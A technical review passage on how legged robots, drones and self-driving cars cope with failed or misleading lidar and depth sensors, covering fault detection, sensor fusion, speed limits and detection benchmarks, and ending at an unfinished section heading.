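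Detecting a collision from these signals is hard. According to Jin and colleagues, impacts are very brief, the measurements are noisy, and a collision with a thigh produces different signals from one with the body or a foot. They therefore varied the shape of the robot's body during training to expose the policy to many kinds of collision. The robot learned to back away after an impact and step sideways around the obstacle. When a foot dropped into a hidden pit, the robot moved away from the pit until it was steady again.

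The table shows how often the simulated robot reached its target within 18 seconds. The comparison policy had the same design but was trained with everything visible, and the planner is a classical one that steers by the map.

| Test | Classical planner | Trained with all visible | Trained with half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, all visible | 100% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Obstacles, all hidden | 53% | 33.3% | 84.0% |
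| Pits, all visible | 100% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Pits, all hidden | 57% | 57.3% | 93.0% |

Hiding every obstacle cut the comparison policy's success rate by 60 points. In the same test, the policy trained with half the obstacles hidden scored only 9.3 points below the comparison policy's original score. Both policies received the same touch signals, so about 51 of the 60 points were due to the comparison policy's lack of preparation. For pits, lack of preparation accounted for about 36 of the 42 points lost. The extra training barely reduced performance when the map was accurate.

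In laboratory tests on a real ANYmal, the policy also got around obstacles it was completely blind to, while the planner always got stuck. The policy still can't handle the opposite error, where the map shows an obstacle that doesn't exist. Like Kojima and Deng's hand-coded agent, it avoids such places, so it never detects the error.

Memory made only a small difference to Jin and colleagues' policy, whereas Wijmans and colleagues' agent could not navigate without it. Jin and colleagues explain that their robot can feel a collision and react immediately, so it has less need to remember earlier movements. The length of the journey probably matters too. A robot can sidestep a single obstacle without a map, but it needs some record of where it has been to find its way out of a dead end in a large building.

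### Where touch comes too late

Stairs suit a blind robot because the steps are much alike, so after bumping into the first one it can predict the rest. *CAP* (2026) shows that this advantage quickly disappears on other terrain. It describes a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a depth camera. One network reconstructs a clean depth image from a damaged one ten times a second, while another estimates the body's state from proprioception alone 50 times a second. The policy always receives both outputs, so it never switches between a seeing mode and a blind one.

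The researchers ran five trials on the real robot for each combination of terrain and camera condition:

| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partly covered | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully covered | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Partly covering the camera barely affected the controller. With the camera fully covered, it succeeded only on stairs. Training may have contributed to the failures, because the researchers deliberately left long, complete camera failures out of training on platforms and gaps. But more practice would probably help only a little, because a robot has to lengthen its stride before it reaches a gap, and it can't feel the gap until its foot is already in it.

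Robots cope more easily when they lose camera input only briefly. In one run over mixed terrain, the robot climbed the stairs with its camera covered, and the researchers uncovered the camera in time for the robot to cross the gap.

The quadruped in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* had a similar problem in simulation when it had to climb high obstacles without its upper front camera. Its policy uses attention, which gives some inputs more weight than others, to focus on the parts of the map where its feet or knees will soon make contact. The policy can give less weight to an unreliable point elsewhere, but it cannot plan a climb onto a surface the robot has never seen. The robot still had its other cameras, so the test does not show what it could do by touch alone.

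### Remembering the wrong terrain

Memory can also mislead a robot when the ground changes. In a CAP experiment, the humanoid climbed four stairs onto a flat floor with its camera covered. The network that reconstructs depth also predicts what comes next, and it kept predicting stairs because it had no new image to correct it. The robot took one unnecessarily high step before returning to a normal stride.

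A version trained without feature dropout took two such steps. Feature dropout is like sensor dropout, but it acts on the output of the depth network instead of the image. During training it sometimes replaces that output with zeros, adds noise, or swaps in the output from another simulated robot, so the policy learns not to rely on it completely. The comparison comes from a single demonstration, so the difference of one step could be chance. An unnecessary high step is harmless on a flat floor but could cause a fall at the top of a descending staircase.

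The quadruped's developers saw a more serious failure when they tried a recurrent network as its mapper. On a high platform unlike those in training, the network wrongly predicted solid floor under the robot's feet, so the robot misstepped and could not recover. The developers suggest that the network had learned to expect flat floor in front of a climb.

Their own system instead stores an explicit map, with a height and an uncertainty for every cell. Its update rule keeps repeated guesses from being counted as new evidence. Suppose the network guesses the height of a cell the robot can't see, with a typical error of 20 cm (a variance of 0.04 m²). Averaging ten such guesses as though they were independent measurements would reduce the variance to 0.004 m², a typical error of about 6 cm, even though the robot still hadn't seen the cell. The rule instead gives each new guess a one-half chance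 of replacing the old one, so the variance stays at 0.04 m².

An explicit map still depends on knowing where the robot is. The real quadruped built its map from depth cameras but tracked its position with lidar, so losing the lidar could corrupt the map.

Intermittent loss might seem the best case for memory, since each gap is short. Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, tested this on simulated robot arms by replacing all of the arm's readings with zeros at randomly chosen moments. The readings were positions and velocities, not images or distances. The table compares their best-performing memory network on the first two tasks with a policy that has no memory:

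| Task | Memory, all readings | Memory, half missing | No memory, all readings | No memory, half missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95% | 9% | 46% | 1% |
| Press a handle | 82% | 7% | 39% | 1% |
| Close a drawer | 54% | 62% | 64% | 37% |

Noronha and Liang report that memory preserves up to 80% of peak performance when half of the readings are missing. That figure holds for closing a drawer, but on the other two tasks the memory network kept less than a tenth of its success rate. The gaps were also short, with only a 1 in 32 chance that any five consecutive readings would all be missing. Training at different rates of loss, which the researchers list as future work, might help. The policy may also have treated the zeros that replaced missing readings as real, because it received no mask identifying them.

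### The cost of contact

All of these robots learn about an obstacle by hitting it, which is safe only at low speed. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h carries more than 500 times as much energy per kilogram as a robot walking at 0.6 m/s. The car also needs about 14 m to stop on a dry road, so it would detect an obstacle by touch too late to stop. A drone is lighter, but it can crash if a propeller strikes a wall, unless a cage protects it.

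A drone would also find it harder to use memory. A walking robot can estimate its movement from its legs, and a car from its wheels, although both estimates drift when feet or tyres slip. A flying drone has no contact with the ground, so indoors, with no camera, range sensor or satellite signal, it would have to calculate its position from measured acceleration. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in that measurement would put the position off by 2.5 m after ten seconds. Wijmans and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would apply to a drone flying through a forest, which lacks the regular layout of a house.

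Even a slow walking robot can't safely discover every hazard by touch. Miki and colleagues warn that their robot may step off a cliff, because its sensors can't detect the ground beyond the edge and the controller treats the surface as if it continues. They suggest that a future version could detect when it is uncertain and probe the ground with a foot before putting weight on it.

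## How can a robot notice that its range sensor has failed, and what should it do then?

A robot can detect missing or late range data with simple checks on its incoming messages. Wrong distances that arrive on time are harder to detect, and the robot usually needs a second source of information to catch them. Once it detects a failure, a slow ground robot can often just stop, but a drone that tracks its position with lidar may not be able to hover without it.

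Many of the experiments described so far skip the detection step, because the researchers switch off a sensor and mark it as missing in the policy's input. On a real robot, the software has to detect the fault itself.

### Checking the timing and the number of valid readings

The simplest detector is a timer that raises an alarm if no message arrives within a time limit. The limit can be tighter for a sensor with consistent timing. On the *AVD* wheelchair, reading the lidar took 89.7 ms on average with a standard deviation of 0.27 ms, while the camera's delay had a standard deviation of 7.08 ms. A limit a few milliseconds above each sensor's average would suit the lidar but reject many normal camera images. The wheelchair's developers therefore argue for basing automatic stops on the lidar and the motion sensor.

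A message can also arrive on schedule but contain an old measurement. Software can catch this by subtracting the measurement's time stamp from the current time. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a broken connection and an out-of-date reading call for different responses. *Maxwait* (2026), which proposes a timing mechanism for distributed systems, suggests discarding late data if delays are rare, but sending a maintenance alert and disabling driver assistance if they are frequent. A routine that runs only when a late message arrives will never run if the sensor stops sending messages, so the robot still needs a timer to detect missing ones.

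Another approach is to train the network to handle late data. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) gives a car's perception network the time difference between the camera image and each lidar point. It also adds training examples in which one sensor is a frame behind the other.

Communication settings can also cause data to be lost without warning. In ROS 2, a program can request reliable delivery, which resends lost messages, or best-effort delivery, which does not. *Teaching Robots to Say “I Don’t Know”* (Abhishek S, Praharaj and M.V., 2026) describes a lidar that offered best-effort delivery while the default receiver required reliable delivery, so the receiver got no scans and no error message. *A Numerically-Robust ROS 2 Port of iG-LIO* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, which caused motion readings to be lost and reordered and contributed to crashes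 in the position-tracking software. The developers changed the setting and added a check that rejects any time step that is zero, negative or longer than half a second.

Software can count the valid readings in each scan that arrives. The wheelchair checks only the 43 or so readings within 30° of straight ahead. If few are valid, the cover may be dirty or some beams may be dead, but a clear path ahead can also cause a low count.

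### When an old scan looks healthy

Suppose a robot is driving at 1 m/s toward a wall 4 m away when its lidar freezes. A faulty program keeps sending the last scan ten times a second, each time with a new time stamp. The messages arrive on schedule, appear fresh, and contain a valid distance for every beam. After three seconds the wall is 1 m away, but the scan still puts it at 4 m. If the robot brakes only when the scan shows an obstacle within 1 m, it will never brake and will hit the wall a second later.

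The robot's wheels provide the missing evidence. After half a second they show that it has moved 0.5 m, so the software can calculate what the lidar should now measure:

expected distance = previous distance − speed × time = 4 − 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 m

The lidar still reports 4 m, which differs from the expected distance by much more than its normal error of a few centimetres. This check works only while the robot is moving and something lies ahead of it. The robot can also check whether successive scans are exactly identical, which is unlikely on a working lidar because of noise, even when the robot is standing still. That test would miss a constant delay, because delayed scans still change.

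The table summarises which checks can notice which faults.

| Fault | Message timing | Count of valid readings | Comparison with another sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans stop arriving | Yes | No, there is nothing to count | No, there is nothing to compare |
| Dirt on the cover | No | Usually | Often |
| Old scan repeated with a new time stamp | No | No | Yes, once the robot has moved |
| Glass that the beam passes through | No | Only if nothing behind it returns the beam | Only if the other sensor detects glass |
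| Mirror | No | Rarely | Yes, if the other sensor measures it correctly |

### Comparing lidar with a depth camera

Abhishek S and colleagues combined several of these checks in SENTINEL, a program for cheap lidars that report distances but not the strength of the returning light. It gives each scan two scores. The first depends on the share of valid readings, v, and the variance of their distances, σ²:

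geometric score = 0.6v + 0.4 × max(0, 1 − σ²/2)

The first score becomes zero if no scan arrives for one second. The second score is the share of lidar readings that agree with a depth camera to within 30 cm.

SENTINEL averages the two scores. If the average is above 0.6, it passes the scan unchanged to the software that tracks the robot's position. Between 0.3 and 0.6, it adds noise to the distances. Below 0.3, it substitutes an empty scan, so the robot tracks its position from its wheels and motion sensor alone.

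The researchers drove a small robot through a 1.85 × 2.45 m arena 50 times, changing the material on a central obstacle. With white cardboard, the geometric score averaged at least 0.91 in every part of the arena. Beside glass, it fell to between 0.24 and 0.34 because many beams passed through and returned nothing. Beside a mirror, it mostly stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 because the mirror returned plausible but false distances.

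Agreement between two sensors is good evidence that a reading is correct only if the sensors fail for different reasons. The depth camera measured the mirror correctly, so it could reveal the lidar's error. It was much less useful with glass, because both sensors use near-infrared light that passes through glass.

SENTINEL would also miss the frozen scan in the example above. The paper gives the geometric score's weight in the average as 0.69 in one place and 0.5 in another. If that score is 0.95 and every reading conflicts with the camera data, the combined score is 0.66 or 0.48, too high to reject the scan. In a corridor test with acrylic sheets all around the robot, the combined score fell only to between 0.34 and 0.45, also above the rejection limit.

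The settings may not suit larger spaces either, because the variance term drops to zero when the distances in a scan have a standard deviation of more than about 1.4 m, even if the lidar is working properly. The paper leaves testing whether SENTINEL improves navigation to future work.

### Gating networks and learned reliability

A neural network can learn how much weight to give each sensor. Patel and colleagues introduced an early example for ground robots, NetGated, in 2017, and followed it in 2019 with *A Deep Learning Gated Architecture for UGV Navigation Robust to Sensor Failures*. NetGated turns the camera image and the lidar image into lists of features, f(camera) and f(lidar). A gating network then calculates a weight for each and combines them:

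f = w(camera) × f(camera) + w(lidar) × f(lidar)

Further layers turn the result into a steering command. If the lidar's weight is zero, its faulty readings can't affect the steering. *Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion* (2018) reports that this design withstood sensor failures better than basic convolutional networks.

However, the network does not always give faulty sensors low weights. Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, tested the gated design, NetGated, on recognising human activities from nine motion signals. They replaced eight of the nine with noise. NetGated often gave a noisy signal a weight of around 0.4 and the only clean signal a low weight. It classified 62.9% of the examples correctly, hardly better than the 62.1% achieved by an ungated network.

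One likely reason is that NetGated learns only from the error in its final answer, which doesn't directly show which sensor is faulty. During training, Shim and colleagues added a small network for each signal, which attempted the task using that signal alone. If that network did badly, training lowered the signal's weight. This raised accuracy to 69.6%. Neither task in their failure tests involved driving, so how much this would help a robot is unknown.

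Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Multi-modal Experts Network for Autonomous Driving*, compared gating methods on recorded drives of a 1/6-scale truck with three cameras and a lidar. The squared error in steering for NetGated, a gated network, was 0.023 whether the lidar was working or disabled. But an ungated network also had the same error in both conditions, 0.026, so gating was apparently not the main reason these networks coped. A network built with only the three cameras had a larger error, 0.036, even though the other networks had the same working sensors when the lidar was disabled. Chance differences in training may therefore explain part of the gaps between networks.

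Fang and Choromanska's network chooses one sensor at a time, which reduces computation from about 205 million operations to between 36 and 58 million. Its steering error rose from 0.020 to 0.033 when the lidar was disabled. The network had trained with the same sensors disabled, so the test doesn't show whether it could recognise an unfamiliar fault.

A more direct method is to train a separate fault detector for each sensor. *M3F-UAV* (2026), a model for drone-based wireless sensing, uses this method to exclude failed inputs before combining the rest. For its colour and depth cameras, the simulated fault is a completely covered image, which is probably much easier to recognise than a false distance.

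A network can also estimate how uncertain its own steering command is. In *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation*, Liu, Amini and colleagues (2021) used such estimates to combine steering predictions on a full-size car. This reduced how often a human had to take over during events unlike those in training, such as sensor failures. Some car perception systems similarly weight camera and lidar features by their estimated reliability.

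### A drone policy that accepts any set of cameras

Once the robot has identified a failed sensor, a validity mask can pass that information to its policy. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, used one in a drone policy that accepts depth images from any arrangement of cameras. The software first converts each pixel (u, v) with depth d into a point p in the drone's own coordinates:

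p = T(d × K⁻¹[u, v, 1]ᵀ)

K describes the camera's optics, and T describes its position and direction on the drone. The software then projects the points from all the cameras onto one sphere, stored as a 90 × 45-cell image, and keeps the nearest distance in each cell. The policy receives the inverse of each distance, 1/r, so open space gives a value near 0. Only the mask distinguishes open space from a cell that no camera covers.

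During training, the policy earned a reward for moving toward observed space:

reward = |a| × q(a)

Here |a| is the commanded speed and q(a) is the observed share of the cells around the direction of travel. The reward for a 1 m/s command is 1 if all those cells are observed, 0.5 if half are, and 0 in a blind spot. Another part of the reward penalises short times to collision, but it counts only observed cells. Without the reward for observed space, the policy could avoid that penalty by flying into a blind spot, although it would still be penalised for an actual crash.

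Rehberg and Alexis trained the policy with one to four cameras, randomly varying their positions, angles and fields of view. They tested it in simulated rooms with 37 obstacles:

| Cameras at the start | Success, none fail | Crashes, none fail | Success, one fails in mid-flight | Crashes, one fails in mid-flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 13% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 87% | 9% | 74% | 15% |
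| 3 | 91% | 6% | 85% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 4% | 92% | 5% |

For drones that began with two cameras, losing one lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points. Drones that flew with one camera from the start did 9 points worse than those with two, so the other 4 points may reflect the difficulty of losing a camera partway through a manoeuvre. For drones with four cameras, losing one lowered the success rate by only 2 points because the remaining three still covered much of the drone's surroundings. The policy also succeeded in 94% to 95% of flights with five to seven cameras, more than it had trained with.

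The mask raised the success rate only when the system also had to reconstruct the distances and the mask from its internal features during training. This full version succeeded in 88% of flights on average, compared with 66% for a version with the mask but no reconstruction, and 76% for a version with neither. Without reconstruction, the mask reduced crashes slightly, from 12% to 10%, but doubled the number of flights that ran out of time. Rasool and colleagues' robot arms also had trouble learning from a mask.

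The researchers then flew a real drone with three depth cameras through a cluttered corridor. In one flight, they switched off the camera in use and simultaneously switched on one facing the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned about 180° to point the working camera at the goal, and continued. In another flight, they cut off one of three active cameras. They report no success rates for the real flights.

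In the simulated failures, the researchers removed the camera's readings and set its part of the mask to zero themselves. If a camera froze or gave misleading readings, the mask would still mark it as valid, so the robot needs a separate detector to update the mask. Small alignment errors are less of a concern, since the policy's performance in simulation did not drop until a camera's assumed sideways direction was wrong by more than about 9°.

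### Blending two driving commands

A controller can also be designed to tolerate bad readings that its checks have missed. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, combined two simple controllers for a simulated racing car. The global controller follows a precomputed route. The local one steers toward gaps in the lidar scan. A small network chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and the car executes

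command = (1 − α) × global command + α × local command

If the global controller steers straight ahead, the local one steers 20° left, and α is 0.25, the car steers 5° left. The network updates α 30 times a second using ten numbers, including the car's speed, the curvature of the route and the clearance ahead. Software smooths changes in α and uses the local controller only when another car is in the way. It stops the car if the clearance is too small or the inputs are too old.

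The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning and tested it on an unfamiliar track, where the car had to overtake a slower one. With a clean lidar signal, the network succeeded in all ten runs. A comparison planner, which simulated several steering angles and rejected those that led too close to an obstacle, succeeded in nine and ran out of time in one.

They then added 5 cm of noise, delayed the scans by 200 ms, and dropped 30% of them, replacing each dropped scan with the last valid one. In up to 40% of scans, they changed 12% of the forward beams to a false distance of 10 cm. As the share of scans with false readings rose, the blended controller's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than the planner's, over 30 runs at each level. The planner failed mainly by running out of time or coming too close to an obstacle.

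Elgouhary and El-Wakeel suggest that the blended controller did better because it uses summaries of the scan instead of checking every beam along each possible path. The choice of summary matters, because if 12% of the forward beams falsely read 10 cm, the minimum and the 10th percentile are both 10 cm, while the 20th percentile falls among the other readings. The paper mentions both a minimum and a low percentile but doesn't specify which the tests used. It also doesn't separate the effect of blending from those of smoothing and the emergency stop.

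The test is also in some doubt because the paper's list of software connections shows the local controller receiving the original scan instead of the corrupted one. If the fault tests used the same connections, half of the blended controller worked from clean data.

Blending can also fail when the controllers disagree. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands may send the robot straight into it.

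### Slowing down to match the sensing range

A robot with a shorter view can often continue at a lower speed. It must be able to stop within the distance R that its sensor can reliably see. If it takes t seconds to react and then brakes with a deceleration of a, the speed v must satisfy

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R

The first term is the distance it travels before braking, and the second is its braking distance. Solving for v gives

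v ≤ √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

With a braking deceleration a = 2 m/s² and a reaction time t = 0.2 s, the speed limit is about 4.1 m/s when the sensing range R is 5 m and 2.1 m/s when R is 1.5 m. R should be the range at which the sensor can detect the hardest-to-detect obstacle the robot might meet, not the range on the sensor's data sheet. In Lötscher and colleagues' test, matt black tubes cut the lidar's range from 10 m to 3 m, which would lower this robot's limit from 5.9 to 3.1 m/s.

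The time a robot takes to detect a fault is part of t, so faster detection lets it drive faster even while its sensor is working. If software waits one second before declaring the lidar silent, as SENTINEL does, t rises from 0.2 to 1.2 s, and the speed limits fall to 2.7 m/s for 5 m of clear space and 1.0 m/s for 1.5 m.

The formula can also be used to work out how the robot should slow down after a failure. If the last good scan showed 5 m of clear space, the robot has 1.5 m left after travelling 3.5 m, and must by then be moving at no more than 2.1 m/s. This assumes that nothing moves into its path. If a person were walking toward it, the robot would have to move more slowly.

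The scanning rate also limits how short a robot's actions should be. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) proposes that an action should take more than twice as long as the interval between scans. With ten scans a second, each movement should last more than 0.2 seconds. This helps keep the obstacle data current but doesn't account for braking distance.

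### Turning, switching sensors and handing over

If only part of the view is missing, the robot can turn to look there with a working sensor, as Rehberg and Alexis's drone did. A project on the University of Michigan's *adaptive trajectory planning in response to partial loss of sensor data* page applies the same idea to off-road vehicles by estimating which part of the lidar's view dirt has blocked, then changing the vehicle's path to bring that area into view. Turning takes time and space, and it doesn't help if every range sensor has failed.

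Switching to another sensor lets the robot continue without turning. In *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation*, Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab (2026) do this pixel by pixel. Their depth camera loses up to 78% of its pixels on reflective surfaces, and they use estimated depth only for the missing ones. Adding the filled-in depth image to a flat lidar scan increased the area marked as obstacles on the robot's map by 55% to 110% over lidar alone. False obstacles would also raise that figure, so it doesn't by itself show that the map was better.

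Switching back requires some caution, because a sensor near its limit could keep going in and out of use. SENTINEL rejects scans only after five low scores in a row and accepts them again only after ten high ones. *Flight-Ready LiDAR-Inertial Odometry for Embedded Drone Platforms* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a lidar position from a late scan can overwrite a newer estimate and make the drone appear to jump backward. The paper's software ignores any position with an earlier time stamp than the current one.

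Handing control to a person works if that person has a good view and enough time to respond. The *AVD* wheelchair has a remote operator, with an automatic layer that can stop the chair but not steer it. A remote operator can't help if the same fault has cut the video link. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 75 m if its driver takes five seconds to respond, which is far beyond the range of many small sensors. The car therefore has to detect a problem early, as Tesla's software tries to do when a camera's view degrades.

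### When stopping is not safe

For a slow robot on level ground, stopping is usually the safest response to a total loss of range sensing. But a drone still has to control its position after it stops. Rehberg and Alexis's drone could hover without its cameras because it tracked its position with radar and a motion sensor. A drone that relies on lidar for both obstacle detection and position tracking loses both if the lidar fails.

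If scans stop arriving, the software in *Flight-Ready LiDAR-Inertial Odometry for Embedded Drone Platforms* keeps estimating the drone's position from the motion sensor. After half a second, it starts updating the estimate in 5 ms steps, which avoids one kind of rapidly growing error. It still can't correct a constant error in the measured acceleration. The error of 0.05 m/s² in the earlier example would shift the estimate by only about 0.2 m in three seconds, so a brief hover may be safe. After that, the drone needs another position sensor or a clear place to land.

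A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and stopping on a railway crossing is even more dangerous. If the car still has a usable camera, slowing down and pulling over may be safer. A walking robot on a staircase may have to finish its step before stopping, because freezing its joints with one foot in the air could make it fall.

If a robot stops for every false alarm, such as a patch of dust, its operators may make the detector less sensitive or disable it. When a reading is doubtful, the robot may therefore be justified in slowing down and checking another sensor before it stops, as long as it can still stop within the space it has recently seen to be clear.

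## How much do self-driving cars depend on lidar?

A car that combines cameras with lidar detects far fewer objects when the lidar fails. One recent detector, trained for such failures, keeps about two thirds of its average precision without lidar, while some older ones detect nothing. The effect on driving is less clear. In some simulator tests, cars built without lidar scored about a quarter lower than cars built with it, but in a test on recorded drives they scored almost the same.

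### How cameras and lidar share one grid

Many recent detectors merge data from the two sensors in a bird's-eye view, a grid seen from above with the car at its centre. In MambaFusion, a detector developed at Qualcomm, the grid has 200 × 200 cells, each half a metre wide. Lidar data fits into the grid easily because every point already has a 3D position. The software sorts the points into small boxes, uses a network to extract features from them, and adds up the features in each vertical column.

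Cameras are harder to fit in, because a pixel gives a direction but no distance. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, describe how a widely used detector called BEVFusion deals with this. For each pixel, the network predicts a probability p(d) for each of a set of distances d, then spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in those proportions:

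feature at distance d = p(d) × pixel's feature

If the network gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to distances of 19, 20 and 21 m, a feature with a value of 10 becomes 2, 6 and 2 at those distances. The software again adds up each column, so every cell holds camera and lidar features side by side. A convolutional network then blends neighbouring cells, which also corrects small misalignments between the sensors, and the last layers predict each object's centre, size, direction and speed.

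If the lidar fails, the network can still detect objects from the camera features, though with less certain distances. But the lidar part of every cell is empty, and a network trained only with working lidar may interpret that as open road.

TransFusion, a detector from 2022, depends on lidar more completely. It first finds candidate objects in the lidar data, then uses the camera images to refine them, so without lidar points it has no candidates to refine. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) reports that TransFusion's average precision fell from 66.9% to 0 when the lidar data was removed. With working lidar and only the front camera, it still scored 64.4%.

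### What the detection scores measure

Most of these tests use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a lidar. Average precision measures how well a detector finds objects of one class, such as pedestrians, while avoiding false detections. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre. Mean average precision (mAP) averages the results over ten classes and four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m). A detection that places a car 1.5 m too far away counts as correct only under the 2 m and 4 m limits.

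The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five kinds of error, in position, size, direction, speed and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked:

NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × average of (1 − error)

Each error is capped at 1. In the RoboDrive Challenge, the 2024 competition that Kong and colleagues organised, BEVFusion had an mAP of 21.6% on faulty data and errors of 0.44, 0.30, 0.53, 0.65 and 0.25. The errors average 0.43, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.57, so the NDS is ½ × 0.216 + ½ × 0.57, or about 39%.

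The NDS looks much better than the mAP because its five errors cover only the objects that the detector found. When a sensor fails, mAP therefore gives a better idea of how many objects the detector misses.

### Losing the lidar completely

Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, trained their detector with sensor dropout at a rate of 15% and then removed each type of sensor in turn. The table shows the share of its normal score that it kept:

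| Sensor removed | mAP kept | NDS kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 67.3% | 79.7% |
| All cameras | 85.2% | 87.9% |

With cameras and lidar, MambaFusion has a mean average precision (mAP) of 74.9%. Without lidar, its mAP falls to about 50%, which is still higher than the 41.7% that BEVFormer, a camera-only detector from 2022, reaches on the same data.

Narayanan and colleagues did not train a camera-only version of their own network, so their results don't show how much of the drop comes from lost information and how much from the network's lack of preparation. They also report no version trained without dropout, which would show how much dropout helped. Their scores need some caution too, because the mAP and errors they list for the nuScenes test set give an NDS of 76.3% by the formula above, but they report 77.2%.

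MambaFusion decides separately for each cell how much to rely on each sensor. It estimates a variance σ² for each sensor's features and a gate g between 0 and 1, based partly on the density of lidar points and the distance from the car. The camera's share is

(g / σ²(camera)) / (g / σ²(camera) + (1 − g) / σ²(lidar))

With g = 0.5, a camera variance of 4 and a lidar variance of 1, the camera gets 20% of the weight. If the lidar variance rises to 16, the camera's weight rises to 80%. This helps only if the network detects that the lidar has become unreliable.

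ReliFusion, a detector by Sadeghian and colleagues, gives each sensor a single reliability rating. It is trained to distinguish matching pairs of camera and lidar data from corrupted ones. Without lidar, its mean average precision is 24.6%, twice that of the best detector they compared it with.

The ratings account for only a small part of that result. With no lidar and none of its three main components, the detector scored 5.1% mAP. Combining features across cameras and over time raised this to 17.2%, and sharing information between camera and lidar features raised it to 20.4%. The reliability ratings added the last 4.2 points. Sadeghian and colleagues give two different NDS values for the complete detector without lidar, 28.7% and 39.7%, so the mAP figures are safer to use.

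### Which points go missing matters more than how many

Besides dead beams, Kong and colleagues define two other lidar faults. In *points dropping*, individual measurements disappear because of a malfunction, bad weather or a transmission problem. In *angular range restriction*, the lidar measures only part of the circle around the car. Detectors perform far better under the first fault than under the second.

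Kumar and colleagues removed lidar points at random from BEVFusion's input, without retraining it. The table gives its mAP:

| Lidar points removed | Lidar only | Lidar and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| 60% | 56.9% | 64.0% |
| 70% | 54.7% | 62.9% |
| 80% | 48.1% | 59.1% |
| 90% | 34.1% | 50.1% |

A camera-only version scored 35.6% mAP, 14.5 points lower than the version with a tenth of the lidar points. Obscuring the cameras did much less harm than losing lidar data. Blurring parts of the images to imitate a dirty or fogged lens lowered the score of the version with clean lidar only from 68.5% to 65.7%, while the camera-only version fell from 35.6% to 20.9%.

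Random removal is a mild test because it thins out every object evenly. A nearby car with 160 lidar points still has about 16 after 90% are removed. Fog removes distant points first and adds false ones near the self-driving car, so real weather could do more damage than randomly removing the same number of points.

Sadeghian and colleagues instead narrowed the lidar's view. Their comparison includes a different detector that is also called BEVFusion, by Liang and colleagues:

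| Detector | Full view | Front 180° | Front 120° | No lidar | Points missing from objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9% | 29.3% | 20.3% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Liang's BEVFusion | 67.9% | 46.4% | 41.5% | 12.4% | 50.3% |
| ReliFusion | 70.6% | 52.4% | 44.9% | 24.6% | 53.1% |

Liang's BEVFusion scored 21.5 points lower when it lost the rear half of the view, while the BEVFusion that Kumar and colleagues tested scored only 4.6 points lower when it lost 60% of the lidar points at random.

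The last column comes from a test that removed lidar points inside the objects' outlines "at a rate of 50%". The test probably removed all the points from about half of the objects. Judging by the random test, scores should have fallen much less if every object had lost half its points. TransFusion kept 52% of its score, roughly what one would expect from a detector that can't see half of the objects.

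Partial lidar data can be worse than none. According to figures that Narayanan and colleagues collected, the BEVFusion model in Kumar and colleagues' study falls to 27.2% when it loses part of the lidar's field of view. That is 8.4 points below its camera-only version, even though it still has working cameras and some lidar data. At least 8 of the 41 points it lost must therefore come from the model being unprepared for the failure.

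MambaFusion shows the same pattern despite its dropout training, scoring 46.0% in that test and about 50% with no lidar at all. Its training probably removed all the lidar data at once, which may have prepared it less well for a half-empty grid than for an empty one.

Better preparation seems to help with faults a detector hasn't seen before. The RoboDrive rules banned contestants from training on faults similar to those in the test, but the best entry in the camera-and-lidar contest still reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 39.5%, compared with 21.6% for BEVFusion. However, its average position error was larger, at 0.54 m rather than 0.44 m, perhaps because the additional objects it found were harder to locate.

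### Distant objects

Lidar provides little information about distant objects even when it works. Ji, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *DepthFusion*, counted the points on each object in a small part of nuScenes. Objects within 10 m averaged 164 points, and those between 30 and 50 m averaged fewer than one. Their detector therefore weights camera features by distance, and in clear weather it relies on them much more beyond about 40 m.

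Removing all lidar points beyond 40 m lowered DepthFusion's mAP for objects in that region from 33.6% to 31.2%, and BEVFusion's from 20.4% to 16.9%. These small losses are weak evidence of robustness, because there were few points to remove. The test mainly shows that DepthFusion was already better at using its cameras at long range.

Whether a car needs to detect such distant objects depends on its speed. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop within 40 m from about 20 m/s, or 73 km/h. At city speeds it therefore doesn't need to detect a stationary obstacle from 40 m away, but at motorway speeds it needs to detect one from even farther.

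### Driving with and without lidar

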